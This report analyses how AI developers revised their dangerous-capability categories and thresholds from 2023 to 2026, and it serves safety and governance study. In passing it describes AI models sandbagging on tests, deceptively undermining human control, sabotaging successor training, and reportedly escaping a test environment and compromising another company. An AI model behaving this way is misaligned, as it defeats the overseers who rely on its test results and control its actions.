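# How taxonomies of dangerous AI capabilities should be revised as models change

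## What a dangerous capability taxonomy is and how it goes out of date

A dangerous capability taxonomy is a list of the severe harms that an AI model could help someone commit, or could commit by itself, grouped into categories such as cyberattack or chemical and biological weapons. AI developers write these lists into their safety policies. Each category has its own tests, and if a model scores high enough, the developer commits to studying it more closely or strengthening its protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The earliest policies date from late 2023, and both the models and the lists have changed a lot since then. When a developer alters a category between one model and the next, the two models' test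 results may no longer measure the same thing.

### Capability and propensity

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable or carry out severe harm, regardless of what it does by default. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these tests from "alignment evaluations", which measure a model's propensity to use its abilities for harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a workable definition of capability, under which a model can do X if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. A model may therefore be capable of talking somebody through making a bioweapon even if it refuses to do so.

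A propensity test examines the model as its users will meet it, including its refusals, but in a capability test refusals can hide what the model is able to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes developers keeping versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions, because even attackers with few resources can often get round the restrictions on the public version. Testers also give the model tools and try several styles of prompt. A low score is reassuring only if they can show that the model was neither refusing nor deliberately underperforming, and even then the reassurance is limited. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the tests of the time could not, in general, rule out a given harmful capability.

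Capability tests and propensity tests cannot replace each other. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure to use harmful tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, so a more capable model was not necessarily safer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a perfectly obedient model that helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned. Shevlane and colleagues put capability first, proposing as a rule of thumb that a model be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this rule, good behaviour is a protection that the developer has to demonstrate.

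### What a category holds together

A category connects a threat model, a set of tests, a threshold and a safeguard. The threat model describes who could cause what harm with an AI model, and by which steps. For biological weapons, it might concern a novice with no laboratory training. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops such a person, testers check whether the AI model can get novices through laboratory protocols. The threshold describes a level of capability, such as the ability to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making and deploying a weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must assess it further or strengthen its safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets developers prepare for a danger that does not yet exist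 without adopting the protections before they are needed.

OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), follows this pattern closely. The company maintains a threat model for each category it tracks and sets two thresholds. "High" means a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means it creates a qualitatively new route.

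Many impressive skills don't belong in a taxonomy of dangerous capabilities. CSIS considers a skill dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on what the user already has. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it is little help to a lone amateur but perhaps a good deal of help to a state with a civilian nuclear industry. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of a risk that belongs in these policies: the model adds something beyond existing tools, the harm would be large, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible.

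The requirement that a model add something can be put as a number. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the harmful capability uplift ratio as

U = HAI / H

where H is how well people perform a task with ordinary tools and HAI is how well they perform it with the AI model as well. Suppose novices complete 2 steps in 10 of a harmless stand-in task using a search engine, and 6 in 10 with the model. Then U = 3. If they could do nothing unaided, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a wholly new capability. The ratio depends on H as much as on the model, and this matters below.

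### The early lists

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine categories of dangerous capability in 2023: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (escaping its environment and acquiring the resources to run copies of itself). They said the list was not exhaustive and expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these capabilities. The list mixes ways of doing damage, such as cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, with capabilities such as situational awareness, which would mainly help a misaligned model evade its overseers.

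A year later, Phuong and colleagues (2024) turned part of this programme into working tests, in areas that included cyber, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, according to *FUSE* (2026), a later evaluation framework. By June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum saw consensus emerging around just three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. In that list, political strategy has no domain of its own, and weapons acquisition has narrowed to weapons of mass destruction.

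### Five revision operations

A developer can change a taxonomy by adding, splitting, merging, redefining or retiring a category. Suppose, for example, that a developer has one category called "cyber" with 20 test tasks. Ten require the model to find flaws in software, and ten require it to run a whole attack, from breaking in to stealing data. The threshold is 14 passes out of 20.

| Operation | What the developer does | What happens to earlier results |
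|---|---|---|
| Adding | Creates a category for large-scale fraud, which no existing category covers | There are none, unless the developer can still test old models |
| Splitting | Divides "cyber" into "finding flaws" and "running attacks" | Recoverable if the developer kept results task by task |
| Merging | Puts those two categories back together | The old scores add up to the new one |
| Redefining | Keeps the name "cyber" but counts only attacks on well-defended targets | The series runs on under one name while measuring something else |
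| Retiring | Drops a category for writing phishing emails, because free tools already do it as well | The series stops |

These choices can change a verdict without any change in the model. Suppose a model passes nine of the flaw-finding tasks and four of the attack tasks, for a total of 13, just under the threshold. If the developer splits the category and sets a threshold of 7 out of 10 for each half, the same model exceeds the threshold for finding flaws. Redefining the category can also make a model look less capable. If eight of the twenty tasks involve poorly defended targets and the model passed all eight, removing them lowers its score from 13 out of 20 (65%) to 5 out of 12 (42%). Anyone reading a chart of "cyber" scores would think the model had become less capable.

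The bundle in the example is real. Shevlane and colleagues put discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them and operating undetected inside a network under one heading, cyber-offence. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Meta had separate entries for an automated end-to-end compromise and the automated discovery of critical flaws, while OpenAI put both in one threshold, joined by "or".

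Official statisticians, who have revised classifications of industries and jobs for decades, use a similar set of operations. A guide to classification terms available from UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, lists creation, deletion, combination, decomposition and transfer. In a transfer, part of one category's contents moves to another existing category, which this report counts as redefining both. The guide also distinguishes real changes, which alter what a category contains, from "virtual" changes, which alter only its name or code. If a developer renames "cyber" as "cyber operations" but keeps the same tasks and threshold, the change is virtual and doesn't count as a revision.

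Assoumou Ndong (2023), in *Generic Statistical Information Model*, applied this typology to the latest revision of the UN's industry classification and found no deletions and only one creation, for social network sites and similar services. Official statistical classifications aim to be exhaustive, so almost everything new already fits an existing class, if only a residual one. Lists of dangerous capabilities don't claim to be exhaustive, so adding a category should be far more common for them.

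### How a category goes stale

Tests usually go out of date first. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In the example, every new model would pass 19 or 20 of the tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes saturation and the leaking of test questions into training data as structural problems, and argues that benchmarks degrade faster than anyone can replace them.

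A category may also go out of date when models improve faster at some of its skills than at others. A single "cyber" score is a fair summary only while performance on its two halves rises and falls together. For the model with nine passes on one half and four on the other, the total doesn't show how well it did on either. CSIS attributes the unevenness between whole domains partly to training, which favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. It seems plausible that training has the same effect within a domain, since it is easier to check whether a software flaw is real than whether an intruder would have stayed hidden for a month.

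Some dangers fall outside every category. Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threat models among the limits of evaluation, and noted that models sometimes have abilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Nobody could have planned for the abilities this uncovered when the model was released. Some developers therefore study how people use their models after release, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests using its four features to decide whether a newly found risk deserves formal inclusion.

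Two categories can also come to describe the same danger. In the 2023 list, the entry for self-proliferation includes exploiting a vulnerability to break out of a computing environment and raising money through ransomware, both of which are also cyber-offence. This overlap didn't matter while models could do neither. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their environment and had then compromised another company, which fits either category. Some overlap is acceptable because one skill can contribute to several harms. There is a case for merging two categories when they rest on the same pathway, tests and safeguards, because the developer is then counting one danger twice.

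Finally, the threat model may change while the AI model's abilities stay the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most cyber thresholds concern help for low-skilled attackers and generally leave out skilled, well-resourced groups. If evidence showed that such groups were gaining the most, developers would need a different threshold and different test subjects. Attackers' existing tools can also change. Suppose that better free software lets the novices from the earlier example complete 5 steps in 10 unaided, while those with the AI model still complete 6. The uplift ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, although the model has not changed and the novices are closer to causing harm. Developers disagree about how to handle this. Measuring against a fixed date keeps results comparable but leaves out later changes in the world. With a moving baseline, many small increases can each seem negligible while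 the total risk climbs, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

Saturation by itself is a fault in the test, and new questions will fix it. The other four are faults in the category, so its boundary has to change. Developers should split a category whose contents have diverged, add one where there is a gap, merge two that duplicate each other, and redefine or retire one whose threat model has changed. A developer that confuses the two kinds of fault will apply the wrong fix. For example, if it redraws "cyber" because models have passed all twenty tasks, it can no longer compare new results with old ones, when harder tasks of the same sort would have been enough. If it instead keeps writing harder tasks for a category whose halves have diverged, it will measure the average of two unrelated things more precisely.

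Saturation can also hide the other faults. When a model passes every test in both halves of "cyber", nobody can tell whether scores on the two halves still rise and fall together. It makes sense to write new questions first, then use the results to judge whether the category's boundary still fits.

### What a taxonomy is for

Whether a category is out of date depends partly on who is using it and for what purpose. The most immediate purpose is to trigger safeguards, so a category should follow the pathway to harm closely enough that the developer knows which protection to add when a model crosses its threshold. Tracking trends instead requires a category whose meaning stays the same from year to year.

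Comparing developers requires shared definitions, which are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies with similar commitments use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, which prevents meaningful comparison. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that each of its members must judge for itself what words like "significant" and "material" mean in its cyber thresholds. Legal duties need wording that an outsider can apply. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for instance, proposes levels of access for outside testers that correspond to requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Researchers can work with the least precise categories, since even a speculative one can direct attention to a problem before anyone knows how to set a threshold for it. How finely a taxonomy should divide capabilities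 therefore depends on its use.

General advice on taxonomies does not settle the conflicts among these purposes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts criteria from Nickerson and colleagues, who say a useful taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Making a taxonomy more comprehensive tends to make it less concise. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) list as essential that a classification be up to date, last for a period of time and provide comparability over time, but keeping it up to date can conflict with the other two.

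The conflict between fitting the present and staying comparable with the past is the hardest of these, and it has led statisticians to argue over how often to revise their classifications. Older UN principles advised revising a classification only every 15 to 20 years. In December 2023 a UN expert committee recommended a five-year cycle for the industry classification (ISIC), and several countries objected strongly. *Implementing a regular revision cycle for the ISIC*, a paper from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, proposed ten years, with an optional update halfway to clarify where new activities belong without changing the structure. Most of the users Eurostat had heard from thought a five-year cycle would reduce comparability more than it would improve relevance.

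AI developers have revised their frameworks much faster. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all on second-generation frameworks by June 2025, less than two years after the first such policies appeared. Ten years between revisions would be too long when models change within months, but at the developers' pace, successive generations of models may seldom be assessed against the same categories.

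## How developers have revised their own categories, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published more than one version of the policy in which they define dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also explain many of their changes in change logs and announcements. These documents show what a company changed, when, and what reason it gave. They can't show whether the new categories detect danger better than the old ones, which would require assessing the same models under both. A company may also have reasons it doesn't state, since a strict category can delay a product.

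### Anthropic's thresholds

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions after the first version of September 2023, up to version 3.4 in July 2026. Six of them changed a category or a threshold. The other two dealt with protection against insiders and oversight of risk reports.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. A model that reached it would need a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards but does not automatically require ASL-3. The company said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the capability levels it had first set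 called for ASL-3. Among the five operations, this counts as a redefinition, though an odd one, because only the response changed and old and new test results remain comparable.

The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's reasons were that such models could make progress too fast and unpredictable for its evaluations to keep up, and that they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

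Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them beforehand. The tests under a category can therefore change without any entry in the changelog. This had already happened once. In the October 2024 note on its web page of dated policy notes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had replaced the autonomy tasks in the 2023 policy with others that it thought better represented work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anyone who rebuilt a series of autonomy scores from the changelog alone would miss this change.

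In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of a remote entry-level researcher at the company. It would reach the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic also added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It presented both changes as clarifying which capabilities would need more than ASL-3 protection, so the research threshold was split because the two levels call for different safeguards.

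At the same time, Anthropic adopted a rule that it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. The rule ties revision to an event rather than to a fixed cycle of the kind official statisticians debate.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed more than any other version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists the changes to the risk categories. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could, for example, manipulate how its successors are trained. It divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with all mention of cyber operations, which it had previously kept under "active assessment" but not made a formal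 category.

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was relying less on preset levels because they had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.

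This explains why Anthropic found thresholds hard to apply, but not why particular categories were added or removed. Williams and Freund found no reason for the removals in the new policy, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. That is plausible, because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI defines severe harm less strictly, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A large cyberattack could meet that definition far more easily. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, while OpenAI gave its Astra model its highest cyber rating two months later.

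In May 2026 Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. According to notes to the definition, the team might have millions of dollars, there might be hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon's effects would have to be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline stays fixed as newer models spread. Anthropic explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

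### Why the automated research threshold kept changing

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced both levels with one, for a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

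Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had already used the two-years-in-one yardstick for AI R&D-5, so the change, which resembles a merger, in effect kept the upper level and retired the lower one. Anthropic also dropped its AI R&D-4 promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

The documents are consistent with the sceptical view that Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were about to cross it. They are also consistent with a more favourable view, because the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new policy also requires regular risk reports.

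Readers then noticed that the new wording was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning. The two differ because researchers' work is only one input to progress, and doubling an input does not necessarily double the output. Anthropic illustrates the chosen meaning with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple:

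baseline year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold effective growth

double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold effective growth in one year

Growth compounds, so fitting two years of progress into one means squaring the annual factor of 9, which gives 81. Doubling it would give only 18.

Anthropic's accounts of this revision differ slightly. On its updates page, it wrote that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the changelog, it made the same general claim but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

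The July 2026 revision addressed a harder case, in which AI speeds up progress but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 3-fold growth a year without AI tools, perhaps because computing power had become scarce, and that AI tools bring it back up to the usual 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but there is no visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count, reasoning that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend may simply continue. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further.

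Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

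Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the drafting history suggests why. Most dangerous capability evaluations give a model a task and check whether it succeeds, but the second situation above concerns a trend, which no single task can reveal. Evaluators have to put successive models' capabilities on a common scale, estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. The estimate of progress without AI will become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because recent examples of unaided progress will run out.

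OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold and some of the same problems. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one. Using 2024 as the comparison gives a stable baseline, but OpenAI would still have to show that the model caused the speed-up. The acceleration would also be well under way by the time OpenAI had several months of evidence.

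Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold for the same capability, but Anthropic had found it hard to measure too.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework in December 2023, with four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated models in each as low, medium, high or critical, and set up a process for identifying unknown risks. The April 2025 version reorganised the list into two tiers. "Tracked" categories have thresholds and required safeguards. "Research" categories could contribute to severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't consider them ready for tracking.

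A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI will track it:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm above the company's bar.
- **Net new:** the outcome is not achievable at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
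- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Four of these closely match the Frontier Model Forum's four features of a risk that belongs in such a policy. The fifth, measurability, can keep a grave danger out of the top tier just because the company has no good way to test for it.

OpenAI separated nuclear and radiological threats from biological and chemical ones and moved them to a lower-status research category. It said that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. None of these reasons depends on a change in the models. If OpenAI gained access to a classified testing programme, one of its main reasons for the lower status would disappear.

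The category that remained covers biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI builds safeguards against both, but it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole category. These evaluations could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

OpenAI split its model autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category because it poses a distinct risk of rapid progress that is hard to follow and needs different tests from the other two parts. Long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation became research categories. OpenAI said that the threat models for these two were not mature enough for tracking but might become so. The split is well reasoned by the standard of the previous section, since the three parts had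 different pathways to harm and at least one needed its own tests.

Two of the research categories were new. "Sandbagging" means that a model performs differently in a test than in real use, typically worse. "Undermining safeguards" covers acts such as deception or planting flaws in the code of safety systems. Both combine ability with propensity, which the other categories mostly keep apart. Both also have consequences despite their lower status. For example, if a model sandbags, OpenAI may adopt a cautious upper estimate of what it can do.

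OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also removed the low and medium levels from every category, saying they had played no operational part in its work.

### OpenAI's unfinished revision

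By August 2026 OpenAI was saying that its Preparedness Framework had to change again. It had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company promised to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to better reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they work in. It did not name any category it would add, split or remove.

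Press reports described a more thorough overhaul. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the company was rewriting its safety rules because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rules no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Both reports dated most of the text to 2023, although the tracking criteria and the two tiers come from the 2025 version.

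OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to its April 2025 framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still groups its capability results under that framework's three tracked categories. The next day the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is organised by the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to release. The next framework may have a similar structure.

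The revision is late by OpenAI's own standard. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not yet specified its responses to those levels. If a model reached Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and described the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI therefore worked out its response to the first Critical model without revising the thresholds or categories.

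### Google DeepMind's additions and merger

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, widened biosecurity to also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, dropped autonomy as a separate area, and added levels for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control.

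Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. The new level covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition applied its own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine learning research. There is a reasonable case for combining them, because a model that does AI research inside a developer has unusually good opportunities to sabotage its successors or falsify evidence about their safety, so one deployment creates both dangers. Anthropic makes a similar observation about where sabotage is most likely in the near term, and expects fully automated research to need stronger versions of the protections needed against sabotage.

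Yet Anthropic keeps sabotage and research ability in separate categories. Its sabotage category applies to a model with only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. Such a model could arrive long before one that can replace a research team. If a developer merges the categories and bases the levels on research ability, the safeguards against sabotage may start too late. The developer could avoid this by keeping an early threshold for sabotage inside the merged category, and the merger would then matter much less.

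Google DeepMind's framework now also has a tier of "tracked" capability levels below the critical ones. The name can be confusing, because OpenAI uses "tracked" for its upper tier.

### The changes side by side

The table lists the main changes and how each affects comparisons between older and newer models. Some changes affected a level or a response but not the category's subject.

| Developer and version | Change | Operation | Effect on comparisons |
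|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Redefining (response only) | Scores stay comparable but trigger less |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research | Adding | No earlier verdicts |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI research threshold becomes two | Splitting | Older models need a verdict at each level |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Adding | No earlier verdicts |
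| Anthropic, February 2026 | Lower AI research threshold goes | Retiring | Verdicts on entry-level automation stop |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons divide into novel and non-novel | Splitting | Old levels match the new ones only roughly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | High-stakes sabotage | Adding | Earlier sabotage reports give a partial starting point |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Radiological and nuclear weapons go | Retiring | The series stops |
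| Anthropic, April and July 2026 | New meaning of "double the rate of progress" | Redefining | One name covers different tests |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | New wording for novel weapons | Redefining | Verdicts from before May may not carry over |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Model autonomy becomes three categories | Splitting | Recoverable if OpenAI kept results task by task |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nuclear and radiological threats leave the weapons category | Splitting | Old combined ratings cover more than the new ones |
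| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Adding | No earlier ratings |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion goes | Retiring | The series stops |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Low and medium levels go | Retiring (levels only) | No ratings below High |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Adding | No earlier verdicts |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | Misalignment joins machine learning research | Merging | Misalignment loses its separate verdict |
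| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | Tracked levels below the critical ones | Adding (levels only) | More readings at the lower end |

Developers often add categories, and they split existing ones four times as often as they merge them. This may be partly because a split usually lets a company attach a lighter response to one of the resulting categories, while a merger does not.

All three developers have also set up a lower tier for capabilities that they take seriously but don't want to tie to strict safeguards. Anthropic used its checkpoint for this, OpenAI its research categories, and Google DeepMind its tracked levels. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved autonomous replication to this tier, six months apart. Moving a capability down instead of retiring it gives the developer a reason to keep testing and lets it move the capability back up without starting a new series of tests. But nobody outside the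 company can say in advance what a bad result will lead to.

### Disputes over persuasion and looser thresholds

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risk does not meet its criteria and because many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, such as standards for labelling where online content came from. It did not go through the criteria one by one, but it mentioned its definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main obstacle. The second reason is strong if the purpose of a category is to trigger safeguards, because a threshold is of little use when no safeguard on the model would do much good.

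There are good arguments against dropping persuasion as a tracked category. The measures that replaced it mostly govern or observe how people use OpenAI's products, and don't establish what a model could do for someone determined to manipulate people. OpenAI says it still studies persuasive abilities, but its promise to publish capability results for each major release covers only the tracked categories. Instead of dropping persuasion entirely, the company could have moved it to a tier created in the same revision for capabilities that fail the tracking criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

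Google DeepMind, which has similar concerns, found the risk of manipulation specific enough to add a threshold for it. OpenAI itself lists harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI made a fair case for removing persuasion from the list of capabilities that trigger safeguards, but a much weaker case for leaving it out of the research tier.

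OpenAI's revised framework dropped the low and medium levels. The critical review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that these levels arguably did nothing, because every new model was at least low, everyone had agreed that medium-risk models could be sold, and by then any decent model was at least medium. It still objects to the change because the levels helped people think about how models differed, on a scale from no danger to critical. OpenAI lost nothing it needed for deciding whether to release models, but outsiders who wanted to see a model approaching the High threshold lost two points on the scale and would now have to look at individual test scores instead.

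Complaints about Anthropic's thresholds mainly concern what the company promised to do on reaching them. Williams and Freund worry most about the end of its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. They think this makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

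Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. One argument for it is that the old policy created a bad incentive. If crossing a threshold means very costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one, and an ambiguous threshold makes it easy not to. They would rather a company be open about its constraints than leave promises in its policy that it won't follow in practice. They also value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

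The incentive argument supports weakening the link between a threshold and a drastic response, but it doesn't require removing the threshold. Anthropic could have kept AI R&D-4 as a level to report on, much as it had kept autonomous replication as a checkpoint in 2024. Because it changed the threshold and the promised response in the same rewrite, outsiders can hardly tell which change was meant to improve measurement and which to free the company from a commitment.

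## Test results and incidents that existing categories failed to fit

A developer's policy document lists the categories of capability it has decided to measure. Checking whether those categories still work requires test results, which developers publish in a "system card" or "model card" when they release a model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in these cards that their models had become too capable for some of their tests to measure, and that they had to find other ways to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

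### Biology tests that no longer settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on which human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports 56% for Astra. Scores this high don't prove that a model would help a novice make a known weapon, but they don't rule it out either. Both companies therefore assume, as a precaution, that their models have reached the threshold for known weapons.

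Refusals make some of the scores hard to interpret. One of OpenAI's tests covers the unwritten knowledge of people who do laboratory work and has a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly but refused many others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, which raises the score to 90%, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. OpenAI thinks this test and one other may be saturated and is considering retiring both. The fault is in the tests, because the question behind the category, whether a novice would get meaningful help, is as clear and important as before.

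Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, is harder to judge. In one of the company's automated tests, the model must predict how well RNA sequences will perform and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, which built the test, has given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of this group on design and the 90th on prediction. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says this was the newest automated test for the threshold that MCNAIR knew of, and Anthropic had introduced it only in May 2026.

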